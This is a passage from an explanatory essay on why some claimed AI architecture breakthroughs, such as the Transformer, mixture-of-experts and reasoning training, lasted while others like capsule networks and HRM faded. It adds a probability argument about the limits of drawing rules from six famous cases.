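The designs that lasted did well on tasks the field already cared about. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer on translation benchmarks that Google and others had spent years trying to improve on. Capsule networks did best on handwritten digits and HRM on puzzles, where success is weak evidence of ordinary usefulness. The evidence for o1 and R1 was stronger because they did well at competition mathematics and programming, which were difficult tests that many developers were already working on.

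Ideas were also easier to adopt when developers could use just one part of them. They could add mixture-of-experts layers or a few Mamba layers to a Transformer and keep everything else, including years of knowledge about how to train it. Reasoning training was even easier to combine with existing models. The Transformer was an exception because it replaced the whole recurrent design, but developers had a strong reason to switch, since it had a low training cost and made good use of parallel chips.

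Comparing a new model with an ordinary network of the same size and training can show early on whether a claim about architecture is right. ARC Prize found within about two months of HRM's release that most of the model's success did not come from its architecture. For reasoning training, a similar comparison between R1 and its base model, which share an architecture, shows that the whole gain came from training.

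Six earlier claims, leaving out Pathway's because it is so recent, can't establish a general rule. Suppose someone tried to explain which of them lasted using unrelated yes-or-no traits, each as random as a coin toss. A single trait would match all six outcomes by chance 1 time in 64. With 50 traits to choose from, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

$$1-\left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{50}\approx 54\%$$

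The cases are also famous and were chosen with their outcomes already known. Many useful changes, such as better ways of representing word positions, spread without anyone announcing a successor to the Transformer, and many failed designs never attracted attention. The sample therefore can't show how often claims of a breakthrough turn out to be right.

Some of the outcomes could still change. The mixture of experts took 26 years to go from the first paper to the layer that made it practical for large language networks, and HRM is less than two years old. Engdahl and colleagues report that a language model with a billion weights, based on HRM's hierarchy, has already done well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics.
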